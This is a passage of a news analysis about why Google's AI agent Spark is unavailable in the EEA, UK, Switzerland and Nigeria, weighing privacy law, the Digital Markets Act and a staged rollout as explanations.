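Google gave no reason on its October help page for excluding the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria. Simons attributed the exclusions to privacy regulation.

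This explanation is plausible. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a legal ground for every use of personal data, and the UK has kept a very similar law. Spark also combines data from many services. The EU's Digital Markets Act restricts Google from doing that across some of its largest services without users' consent. But that act doesn't apply in the UK, Switzerland or Nigeria, so it can't explain the whole list.

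Processing other people's emails is unlikely to be the only obstacle in Europe, because Google already offers the Gemini chatbot there and has published its legal grounds for using it there to summarise a contact's email. The difficulty may lie in what Spark adds, such as acting on websites, saving sign-in cookies and sharing data with third parties on its own judgement, though Google hasn't confirmed this.

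The delay could also be fairly ordinary. In June, Google excluded Australia, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea as well, then opened Spark to subscribers there four weeks later. All five have their own privacy laws, so Google may have been checking legal systems one at a time and leaving the most demanding until last.
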